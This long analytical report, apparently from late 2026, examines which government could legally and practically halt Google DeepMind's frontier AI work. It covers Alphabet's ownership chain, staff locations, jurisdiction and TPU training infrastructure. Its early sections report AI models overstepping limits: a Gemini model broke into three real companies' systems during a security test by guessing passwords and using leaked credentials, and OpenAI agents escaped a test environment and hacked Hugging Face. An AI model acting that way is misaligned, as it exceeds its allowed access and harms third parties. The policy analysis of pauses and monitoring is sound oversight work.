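# Which government could actually stop Google DeepMind's frontier work

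## What would have to stop, and what counts as stopping it

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, the US company that owns Google. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an in-house research group. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot app and much of the AI that Google sells to other businesses. According to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), the family as of December 2026 includes Gemini 4 Neon, the newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, the most powerful, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

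According to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over operations and the development of Gemini. Hassabis still advises on models and research from London, according to Exame's *Nobel de Química deixa comando do DeepMind em reestruturação do Google* (2026). It is hard to say which government could order the laboratory to stop, because its chair works in Britain, its owner is American and its staff work on several continents.

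### Why the question is live

On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests models for several laboratories, was running the test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but the company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment had an internet connection that Irregular had not meant to provide. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it found login credentials in a public repository and used them.

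Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said Gemini stopped on its own in all three cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. The same article reports that Google does not regard the cases as misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). In both statements, Google is judging its own model. A spokesperson also said the company notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

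The intrusions happened in May, Google detected them in July, and the public learned of them in September, after the Wall Street Journal got the story. An order to stop the test in May would have required somebody to notice the problem by then, and Google itself had not. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have helped either, because laboratories do this kind of testing before release.

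Six days before Google's confirmation, Hassabis, Google DeepMind's London-based chair, publicly backed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, which called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He tied this to Google's own proposal for an American standards body. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) describes a body that would be either under federal supervision or self-regulating like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would decide which models count as frontier models and coordinate tests with federal agencies and national laboratories.

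His post did not commit Google to pausing anything, and he no longer ran Gemini when he wrote it. Rishi Sunak, the former UK prime minister, who now advises Anthropic, went further the same day. He wrote that voluntary testing before release "isn't enough now", in a post quoted in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen*. The companies may also need government help to slow down together, for legal reasons. Bloomberg reported, according to Hindustan Times, that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let competitors coordinate their pace.

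### The four parts of frontier work

Frontier work means training, testing, running and improving the most capable Gemini models, including their use inside the company. An order to stop this work has to specify what must stop, and the work has four parts that depend on different things.

The most visible part of the work is the large training run. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. The model first learns to predict text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Google trains on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips of its own design, which it groups into pods that work as one machine. A run needs its pods for weeks or months, along with steady electricity, data and a few engineers to deal with faults. Engineers regularly save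 a copy of the weights and can restart from the last one, so a pause delays the run and leaves expensive chips idle but destroys very little.

Serving means running a trained model to answer requests. It needs a copy of the weights, some chips, power and a network connection. Serving is harder to shut down than training because one working copy takes far fewer chips than a training run, and whoever holds the weights can move them to another site. Some requests come from Google's own staff, and its internal teams reported that Carbon could work for days on bugs deep in large codebases, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026). Reinforcement learning, a form of training, also requires running the model to produce an enormous number of attempts, which software then scores. An order that banned "training" but permitted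 "running models" would therefore lead to legal disputes over machines that do both at once.

Research by people would also have to stop. The researchers need a right to work where they live, access to code and weights, and enough chips for small experiments. A government can close an office, but the researchers keep what they know and can take it elsewhere. Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist until August, left that month with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, and Alphabet is to be an investor and its cloud partner, as Exame reported. Other senior researchers went to OpenAI and Anthropic in the same period. An order that named only Google would not have applied to any of them after they left.

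Release and sale need customers, contracts and countries where the product is legal, and they are the easiest part for a regulator to see. Google announced Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October 2026 and offered it first to a chosen group of cybersecurity professionals (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). On 10 November it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

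Blocking a release does not stop the other parts of the work. Observers had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, but Google had still not launched it in early August, according to ETV Bharat. By the end of October, the company had provided customers with a stronger model. No government had ordered the delay, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a laboratory can keep advancing even when a product misses its launch.

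### Three grades of halt

"Stopping Google DeepMind" could mean at least three things, and a power strong enough for one may be useless for another.

Stopping has three grades, from least to most severe. In a *run pause*, the laboratory suspends one large training run for some weeks. In a *training stop*, all frontier training ends, but staff and customers go on using existing models. In a *laboratory stop*, all training ends, and so does all use of the models inside the company.

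| Part of the work | Run pause | Training stop | Laboratory stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | One run waits; the rest continue | All frontier runs stop | All runs stop |
| Serving | Continues | Continues for staff and customers | Stops for staff; customers may keep access |
| Research by people | Continues | Continues with existing models and small experiments | Continues only without the models |
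| Release and sale | One model may be late | Finished models stay on sale | Finished models may stay on sale |

During a training stop, researchers could still use Gemini to write code, prepare data and test ideas for the next run, so the laboratory would end the halt with better methods than it had at the start. A laboratory stop would prevent this, but it would be hard to enforce because staff could open the public Gemini app. The app had more than 950 million monthly users by August, according to figures from Alphabet's chief executive that Exame reported, and an inspector would have to tell a researcher's questions apart from everyone else's.

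OpenAI's 2026 pause is a real case to compare the run pause with. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

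Throughout the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research, and work on products for customers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But it also briefly went beyond a run pause, bringing part of the laboratory close to a laboratory stop. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

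Even this limited halt caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The OpenAI pause, though, makes a government-ordered halt look easier than it would be. OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again, and its engineers knew what each workload did. An official drafting a halt order would need that knowledge or the company's cooperation. Checking compliance would also be difficult. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when the two weeks had begun. On the delay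 to Astra, the model OpenAI was then preparing for release, a White House official said only that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Making a rule and getting it obeyed

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of authority that people usually lump together as "jurisdiction." One is prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's right to make rules about a person or activity. A state can legislate for conduct on its own territory and for its nationals abroad, including companies formed under its law. Many states also claim a right to regulate foreign conduct that has serious effects at home.

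Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's right to compel compliance with those rules by searching premises, seizing machines or arresting people. It ends at the border unless the other state consents. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit in the 1927 *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, and states still accept it.

If the UK Parliament made it an offence for any company with a London office to train a model above a certain size anywhere in the world, British courts would apply the statute. British police could search the London office and arrest people in Britain, but they could not switch off the chips in an American data centre. The United States would be better placed, because it could order Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, to make its subsidiaries stop. American officers still could not clear the London office themselves.

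In practice, a state's power to stop the work depends on its enforcement reach, meaning its ability to get an order obeyed through the people, premises, money or machines in its territory. A state with no control over the machines may still get the company to obey if the company has enough to lose there. The Gemini test also involved a third country, Israel. A US or UK order could have made Google withdraw its model from Irregular's test, but neither state could have sent officers into Irregular's office in Tel Aviv.

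### Five questions for every power

Dozens of laws apply to a company like Alphabet, but most could not halt a training run. Five questions identify the ones that could.

1. Does the statute allow an order to stop? Many powers let an authority demand documents, require a repair or impose a fine afterwards. These can slow a laboratory down without halting it. The object of the power matters as well: one that covers only the supply of a product can block a release but leaves training alone.

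2. Whom does the order bind? It might be Alphabet, its US operating company Google LLC, or DeepMind Technologies Limited, the UK company that sells research services to the rest of the group. It might also be a single employee, or an outsider such as an electricity supplier. If an order binds the wrong company, that company can comply in full while its sister companies carry on with the work.

3. How fast can the authority act? Google took thirteen days to get Carbon from announcement to general availability. Inside OpenAI, once monitoring raises its highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. No statute has to match that, but an authority that must consult for three months will miss any run that finishes in two.

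4. What follows refusal? A company as rich as Alphabet can treat a capped fine as a running cost. Prison for directors, contempt of court or the seizure of equipment would be harder to absorb, provided that the directors or the equipment are within the state's reach.

5. Can a court suspend the order? Alphabet would very probably sue, and judges in both countries can put a government order on hold until they have decided the case. The effect depends on the grade of halt. If an order pauses one run for two weeks, a month's suspension defeats it completely, whereas a training stop meant to last a year would lose only a month.

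## Who owns Google DeepMind, who employs its staff and where they work

A halt order has to name a person or a company, and Google DeepMind is neither. It is an organisation inside Alphabet, so it cannot own a computer, sign an employment contract or appear in court. Its chair, Hassabis, therefore lacks the powers that company law gives the chair of a board. Anyone drafting an order would have to find out which Alphabet companies own which assets, and which key people live within the government's jurisdiction.

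An order sent to DeepMind Technologies Limited, the founders' original company, would achieve little, even though the company still exists and has a London address.

### The chain of ownership

DeepMind Holdings Limited, a UK company, owns the only share in DeepMind Technologies Limited, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The report names Google LLC as an "intermediate parent undertaking" and Alphabet Inc. as the "ultimate controlling party", but it does not name any companies between DeepMind Holdings and Google LLC. Such companies would not change who is in control, but if one is in a third country, the courts there could give it orders too.

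Alphabet is a Delaware corporation with its head office in Mountain View, California. Its class A shares carry one vote each, its unlisted class B shares carry ten, and its class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the class B shares. In recent years this has given them slightly more than half of all votes, although they own a much smaller part of the company by value. Together they can choose the board, which appoints the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Outside shareholders could file a resolution to pause Alphabet's AI work, but they could not pass it if both founders voted against it.

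Brin, one of the two people with the deciding votes at the top of the ownership chain, also takes a direct part in the work. In June 2026 he said he was deeply involved with Gemini and worked closely with Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). "I poke and prod him and the team," he said.

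This ownership structure favours the United States, because an order to Alphabet binds the company that can replace the directors of every company below it. Britain can give orders to the two companies at the bottom, DeepMind Technologies Limited and DeepMind Holdings Limited, but they have no power over their parent companies.

### What the UK company contains

The 2024 accounts, which the directors approved in July 2025, clearly show what kind of company this is. The 2025 accounts were due at the end of September 2026, so newer figures may exist.

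In 2024 DeepMind Technologies Limited had a turnover of £1,325 million, down from £1,527 million in 2023. All of it came from other Alphabet companies, which pay the UK company for research and development, and it does not sell Gemini to anybody. Its fees include a margin, and its 2024 turnover was about 19% higher than its administration expenses of £1,114 million. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in London. According to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), the US parent repays OpenAI UK's costs and adds an agreed margin, so the subsidiary reports a profit while the group loses billions. The £174 million profit that DeepMind Technologies Limited made in 2024 likewise reflects Alphabet's internal pricing, and does not measure what the laboratory earns or what Britain could take away.

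Staff and related costs were the UK company's largest expense in 2024, at £1,012 million, or 91% of administration expenses. Yet the company has no staff of its own. "The Company's workforce is directly employed by other Alphabet group companies," the directors write, in a statement that Alphabet also publishes on its website as DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. Those companies pay the researchers and bill the UK company for them.

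The company's administration expenses other than staff fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attributed the overall drop in expenses to smaller bills from other group companies, but did not itemise them. Alphabet may have stopped passing some large cost, perhaps computing, through the UK company, but that is a guess. By the end of 2024, the company's business consisted almost entirely of buying researchers' time from its sister companies and selling the results back to the group.

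The company has almost nothing an enforcement officer could seize. Its physical assets had a book value of £176,000, all of it furniture and fixtures, and it had written its computer equipment down to zero. A single rack of modern AI servers costs far more than that. Its energy use was that of an office building and did not suggest a training site.

Freezing its money would not help much either. The company puts its cash into a pool that Alphabet runs for the whole group, so £459 million of its £687 million in assets is money owed by sister companies. The British tax authorities owe it another £212 million in VAT and corporation tax, which makes the UK government its biggest debtor outside Alphabet. Ministers could not keep that money as a punishment without a law that allowed it, and Alphabet would barely notice the loss, since it expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure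 and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

Google LLC has promised in writing to support the UK company for at least twelve months from the approval of its accounts, so that it can pay its creditors. But a very large fine on the company would not necessarily cost Google LLC the same amount. The company had net assets of £556 million at the end of 2024, mostly money owed to it by the rest of the group and the tax authorities. If a fine far exceeded that, Google LLC would have to decide whether to keep paying or let the company fail and buy its research from another subsidiary.

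The company had two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom leads the laboratory. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a profile that draws on the company register, lists one director as a US resident with twelve years in post, which matches Yi, and the other as a resident of Ireland. A threat of prison works best on directors who live in the country making it, but British prosecutors would have to begin with an extradition request for either of these two.

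The UK company's directors may learn of a problem after the Alphabet board does. According to their report, management gives the Alphabet board the relevant information about research collaborations and compliance, and the directors then receive the same information.

### Who employs the researchers, and who owns Gemini

The UK company's accounts do not show which Alphabet company employs the London staff. It is most likely Google UK Limited, Google's main British subsidiary. In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of the laboratory's London staff. They sent their request in a letter to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson then said that "Google UK" had received a request concerning "Google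 DeepMind UK employees", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

The Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that rules on union recognition, dealt with an application from the same two unions in 2025. The employer in that case was Google UK Limited, according to the title of the committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). The committee's summary does not specify which group of workers the case concerned, so the case suggests but does not establish that this company employs Google DeepMind's staff. The unions applied to the committee again on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. A recognition claim has to identify the employer, so the committee's decision should name it and may soon settle the question.

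Who employs the researchers matters because an employer can tell its staff to stop. If Google UK Limited employs them, a British order to that company would reach them directly, through their contracts. The order would need careful wording, however, because most of Google's UK employees do work unrelated to training Gemini, such as selling advertising or maintaining Android. Google has roughly 7,000 employees in the UK, according to *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* on the news aggregator Ground News.

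Ownership of the models is less clear. The UK company sells research as a service, and its accounting policy says that control of the service passes to the customer as the work is done. This suggests that the results belong to whichever group company is paying. The only intangible asset on the UK company's balance sheet is £1.2 million of goodwill, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't own the models. Accounting rules make companies record most research spending as a cost in the year they spend it, so a company can own a valuable invention that doesn't appear in its accounts. Ownership depends on the service agreements between the Alphabet companies, which the accounts do not reproduce.

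Patents are easier to trace because patent offices publish the names of owners, and many patents on the laboratory's older inventions name DeepMind Technologies Limited. But they would give a government little power to stop the work. A patent is a right to stop other people from using an invention, so a court that took all the UK company's patents away would not shut down any chips. Alphabet could also transfer any patents the company still held to another subsidiary with a signed agreement.

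Access to the weights matters more than legal title to them. Companies protect weights mainly by keeping them secret, and whoever administers the machines that store them decides who can copy or run them. DeepMind Technologies Limited owns almost no machines, so some other Alphabet company must be storing Gemini's weights. If ordered to delete or hand over the weights, the UK company could truthfully reply that it did not have them.

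### What an order to each company would reach

| Order addressed to | Would reach | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | The research it sells to the group; two directors who live abroad | Staff contracts, chips, weights and sales of Gemini |
| Google UK Limited | Very probably the work of the London staff | Staff in other countries, and any chips and weights that other companies hold |
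| Google LLC | Google's main US operations and the companies below it | Work that Alphabet shifts to a subsidiary outside Google LLC |
| Alphabet Inc. | Every company in the group, through its power to appoint directors | Researchers who leave for other employers |

If a British minister ordered DeepMind Technologies Limited to stop all frontier research, the company could fully comply by ending its service agreements. Google LLC could then sign a new agreement with Google UK Limited. If Google UK Limited employs the staff, the same people could continue the same work at the same desks without anyone breaking the order.

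When an English court grants an injunction, outsiders who know about it can be in contempt of court if they deliberately help someone break it or deliberately defeat its purpose. Google UK's managers would therefore risk contempt if they took over work that a judge had just stopped. But this rule developed for court injunctions, and a minister's order binds only the people whom the statute allows the minister to bind. A competent drafter would name every British company in the group and specify the activity in detail, but the order would still not oblige the Americans to stop.

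An American order would be easier to draft. A single order to Alphabet and the companies it controls would also cover the London staff, because Alphabet could instruct Google UK to suspend their work. They would still be paid under British employment law, but that law does not give them a right to train models.

### How London lost control

Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, gave up legal control of their company on 24 January 2014. They resigned as directors that day, along with the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Yi and two others joined the board, according to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014). News that Google was buying the company broke two days later. The founders kept running the laboratory for years, but as managers whom Google could replace.

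DeepMind's founders had tried to protect themselves in the sale. Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the company's technology, which could have given people outside Google's management a say over the most dangerous work. Years later, Google had still not published the names of the board's members. A board with a legal right to forbid a training run could halt frontier work, but this board's powers and members are unknown, so it does not belong on a list of bodies that could.

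By 2015 Google Ireland Holdings, an Irish company, owned DeepMind Technologies Limited. DeepMind Holdings Limited, a British company, has since replaced it as the owner. Neither owner ran the research. The change shows how easily Alphabet can add or remove a country in the middle of the ownership chain, so a legal strategy that depended on one of these middle companies might fail after the next reorganisation.

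The founders also spent years negotiating for a new legal structure that would give the laboratory more independence from Google, arguing that no single company should control the most powerful AI systems. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. If the talks had succeeded, the laboratory might have had trustees or directors with their own legal duties, which a British court could have enforced, and possibly a right to refuse instructions from Mountain View. As it is, the laboratory's leaders can object to what Alphabet wants but cannot overrule it.

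The UK company's directors describe the April 2023 merger with Google Brain as an "internal alignment of priorities" that had no effect on the company's operations, which would make it harder to argue that the merger triggered a British review. In practice, the merger joined the London researchers to a group in Mountain View, and the two groups kept working on separate continents. According to The Straits Times, this separation slowed decisions and frustrated staff on both sides.

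Control of Gemini then moved to California in steps. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, and announced that Kavukcuoglu would move from London, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu also remained the laboratory's chief technology officer under Hassabis. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped back, and Kavukcuoglu took charge of "Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams", according to a Pichai memo in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Until then he had reported to both men, and he now reports only to Pichai.

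Three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power from London to Mountain View, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. A Google spokesperson disputed that, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts could be accurate, because many senior people can work in London while the person who decides whether a Gemini run goes ahead works in California. For a halt order, where that person works matters more. Alphabet can also withdraw the autonomy it has granted, and it ended the talks that would have made that autonomy permanent.

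The dispute over military work helps show who decides. In April 2026 Google gave the US Department of Defense permission to run Gemini on its classified systems for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 Google staff, including some senior people in the laboratory, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on the laboratory's AI safety team, resigned in June after months of internal lobbying. The deal stood, and it was what finally led the London staff to start the union drive.

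A recognised union would not change this very much. According to LBC, Google understands recognition to cover bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but not business strategy. The staff are also asking for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which is close to what the founders thought they had secured when they sold the company twelve years ago.

### Where the people are

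Kavukcuoglu is the only Gemini co-lead still at the company. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI in June 2026, and Oriol Vinyals left in August to join Jeff Dean's new company. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads a major AI coding effort, also moved from the UK to California, according to The Straits Times. Hassabis is staying in London, where Google recently unveiled a new office.

Other London veterans have left Google DeepMind altogether. David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, left to found a company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic with two AlphaFold colleagues.

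Alphabet's annual reports don't give a separate employee count for Google DeepMind, only a total for the whole group, which was more than 180,000 at the end of 2024. Press reports in 2025 commonly put the laboratory's staff at about 6,000, but that number is uncertain and depends partly on whether it includes the Gemini app and developer teams. A range of 5,000 to 7,000 allows for this.

The best figures for London staff come from the union dispute. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives more than 1,000 workers at the London offices, and Computer Weekly has a similar number. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200 as the size of the office. All of these figures count the people the unions hope to represent. According to Nolan, Google and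 the unions have argued about whom to include, so the London total could be higher, and 1,000 is best treated as a minimum.

The accounts allow a rough check on headcount. If the £1,012 million staff bill for 2024 paid for 1,200 people, each cost about £843,000, including shares and other benefits. OpenAI's 110 London employees cost more, an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, about two-thirds of it in shares. At that average, DeepMind's bill would cover only about 430 people, which the union figures rule out. At £500,000 each, it would cover about 2,000. The bill also includes some "other related costs", so it probably paid for slightly fewer people at any given rate of pay. Two thousand is a reasonable high estimate, though the number would be higher if staff cost less than £500,000 each on average.

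| Estimate | London staff | Whole laboratory | London's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 7,000 | 14% |
| Middle | 1,200 | 6,000 | 20% |
| High | 2,000 | 5,000 | 40% |

London therefore has roughly a fifth of the laboratory's staff, or two-fifths on a generous reading of the evidence. Google Brain was based in Mountain View, and Gemini's leadership is now based there. The laboratory also has researchers in New York, Zurich, Paris, Montreal, Toronto, Bangalore, Tokyo and other cities, but Alphabet's annual reports do not break them down by site. A British order that emptied the London office would leave most of the staff at work. An American order aimed only at staff on US soil would also leave a considerable group working abroad, so it would make more sense to address the order to Alphabet.

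### What would stall without London

The share of staff is only a rough guide to the share of the work. A laboratory that lost 20% of its people could lose far more than 20% of its output if they were the ones who understood a crucial piece of software, or far less if others could take over their projects.

Large training runs would probably be disrupted least, because the few engineers who monitor a run can do so from anywhere with access to Google's systems, and their colleagues in California could restart one without London's involvement. Teams that share night duty between London and California would respond to faults more slowly for a while, and a run that depended on code only one London group understood might have to wait until someone else learned it.

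Research that London leads would suffer more. Researchers rarely write down everything they know about a project, such as which experiments have already failed, why a piece of code contains an odd workaround and which half-finished ideas are worth continuing. A team in Mountain View could inherit the code and results on the first day but might need months to become as productive as the team it replaced. Products would fall in between, because the roughly 1,000 people in the unions' application hold product-focused roles, but Google also has product engineers in other countries.

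Several of Google DeepMind's best-known safety researchers have long worked in London. If a government closed only the London office to reduce risk, it could end up increasing that risk by removing some of the people who test the models for dangerous behaviour while training continued in the United States.

Jumper and Shazeer left in June 2026, and Dean and Vinyals in August. By the end of November Google had released four new Gemini models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and had regained ground against its rivals, according to Mathur. This suggests that no single leader is indispensable, but it is weak evidence about the effect of losing the London office. Google claimed in August that it had already begun training Gemini 4, so the people who left had contributed to the models that followed. A few dozen departures over several months also give colleagues time to adjust, which an order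 that stopped 1,200 people on one morning would not.

The laboratory may also be becoming less dependent on any one group of people. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to build their successors, and that this has driven the recent jump in what Google's models can do. He gave no measure of how much work the models have taken over, and as the head of a laboratory he has an incentive to present their contribution favourably. But if he is right, engineers in California could use Gemini to read and continue the London office's code, and losing that office would set Google back less with each new model.

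The union campaign includes talk of "research strikes", in which employees would refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that a vote on union recognition was coming soon. A strike would give better evidence than any headcount of how much of Gemini depends on London.

The time available for a handover could matter more than the number of people. If a government gave three months' notice of an order, London staff could use that time to document their work, train colleagues abroad and move their projects. If the order took effect immediately and barred London staff from helping with frontier work, the handover itself would be illegal. A British order would therefore be most disruptive without notice, but the consultation that many statutes require makes that difficult.

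Google could also try to move its staff to the United States. The usual route is the L-1 visa, which lets a multinational company transfer an employee who has worked for a related company abroad for at least one year in the previous three. There is no annual limit on L-1 visas, and companies can pay for a decision on the initial petition within fifteen working days, although the employee still needs a visa from a US consulate. Eminent researchers can use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability. A few key people could probably move within a couple of months. Moving several hundred would take much longer, and many have partners with jobs and children at school in London. The US government decides who gets these visas, so it could speed up or block a move intended to avoid a British order.

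Foreign researchers who stayed in Britain on a UK Skilled Worker visa would be tied to the employer that sponsors them. Google would have to check whether the sponsorship still covered them before putting them to work for another company in the group.

Notice periods and non-compete clauses restrict people who leave a company, so they would do little to stop a transfer inside Alphabet, but they would affect anyone who resigned to get around an order. Senior employees in Britain commonly owe three months' notice, and press reports in 2025 described non-compete terms of six months to a year for some of the laboratory's London researchers, during which Google would pay them to stay away from rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google can waive these terms, and California does not enforce non-competes, so a researcher who moved there would be in a stronger position. For some months, the contracts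 would keep experienced researchers who stayed in London from continuing frontier work at a company the order did not name.

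## Where Gemini is trained and served

Google's London researchers start training jobs over the company's network, on machines that may be in Ohio or Nebraska. A government would have to know where those machines are to halt frontier work by switching them off, but Google's technical reports on Gemini do not name the data centres.

### From one chip to a million

A TPU is a chip that multiplies large grids of numbers very fast, which is most of the work in training a model. One chip is far too small for a frontier model. Google does not publish the size of its largest models, so suppose that one has a trillion weights. During training, the software typically stores each weight in four bytes, along with two running averages of the same size that it uses to calculate the next change to that weight. Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has 216 gigabytes of fast memory, according to *Inside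 the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The model and its running averages take up 12 terabytes, so it would take 56 chips just to hold them. Google uses thousands more to finish sooner.

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, many copies of the model process different batches of examples, and the software calculates how each copy's weights should change to improve its predictions. The software then averages these changes and applies the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

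Google's smaller open models show how the chips divide this work. Google trained the 7-billion-weight version of Gemma on 4,096 chips in 16 pods, according to *Gemma* (2024). Each pod held 16 copies of the model, and each copy was spread over 16 chips. The chips sharing a copy had to exchange data constantly, so they sat in the same pod, where special cables link them directly. Only the averaging across copies had to use the ordinary data-centre network between pods.

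The pods have grown with each generation of chip. The pods that trained the first Gemini Ultra had 4,096 chips. Optical switches could rearrange blocks of 64 chips in about ten seconds, so engineers could swap in a spare block without touching a cable. Pods of Ironwood, the seventh generation, have 9,216 chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure.

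Software called Pathways connects the pods and lets a single Python program direct every chip in a run, even when the chips are in different buildings. Google's engineers can end a run by stopping that program from wherever they have access to it. A government that cuts the power to one building stops only the chips inside.

Google Cloud claims that its latest network can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, or more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. This is a sales claim about what the hardware allows, and does not mean that any Gemini run has used a million chips.

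### What Google has disclosed

Google has described its training hardware in less detail as its models have become more capable. Its 2022 report on PaLM, a predecessor of Gemini, named Google's Oklahoma data centre as the training site. The first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), states that Gemini Ultra was trained on TPU v4 chips in "multiple datacenters" that Google owns, but does not identify them. Google described the same arrangement for Gemini 1.5.

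*Gemini 2.5* (2025) has the most useful detail for judging what an interruption would do. Google trained these models on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, again in multiple data centres. Hardware failed several times an hour. When it did, the controlling program dropped the affected group of chips and, after a delay of tens of seconds, continued with the rest at about 97% of full speed. Without this feature, the run would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines. The chips spent 93.4% of the whole run computing. About half of the remaining time went on these automatic rearrangements and half on rare cases in which the automatic recovery failed.

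Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, was much shorter. It described training on TPUs with Pathways and JAX, a programming library, but gave no chip generation, number of chips or location. Gemini 4 was already in training by August 2026, but its hardware can only be inferred. Vahdat announced the TPU 8t in April and promised it to customers "later this year", and Google can use its own chips before it rents them out. Google may have trained Gemini 4 on Ironwood, TPU 8t or both.

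Google has confirmed that it trains Gemini on TPUs and that earlier runs used several data centres. It has not said which ones, or whether they were all in the same country. "Multiple datacenters" could mean two buildings on one campus or campuses in three states, and an order against a single site would have very different effects in those two cases. Before drafting the order, a government would have to demand Google's records to find out which is true.

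### Training across distant regions

Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, meaning that every copy of the model finishes a step before any copy begins the next, so one slow or badly connected pod delays all the others. That gives Google a reason to keep a run's pods close together, and it has built campuses in groups. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter Data Center Richness, cites two Google clusters as examples of the industry's move towards training across several campuses. One is around Omaha, Nebraska, and includes Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa, and the other is around Columbus, Ohio.

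Google DeepMind is developing a method called Decoupled DiLoCo that would loosen this constraint. It divides the chips into separate groups that each train their own copy of the model for many steps without waiting for the others. From time to time, each group sends its changes to a central program, which merges them, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). If one group fails, the rest keep training, and the failed group can rejoin later.

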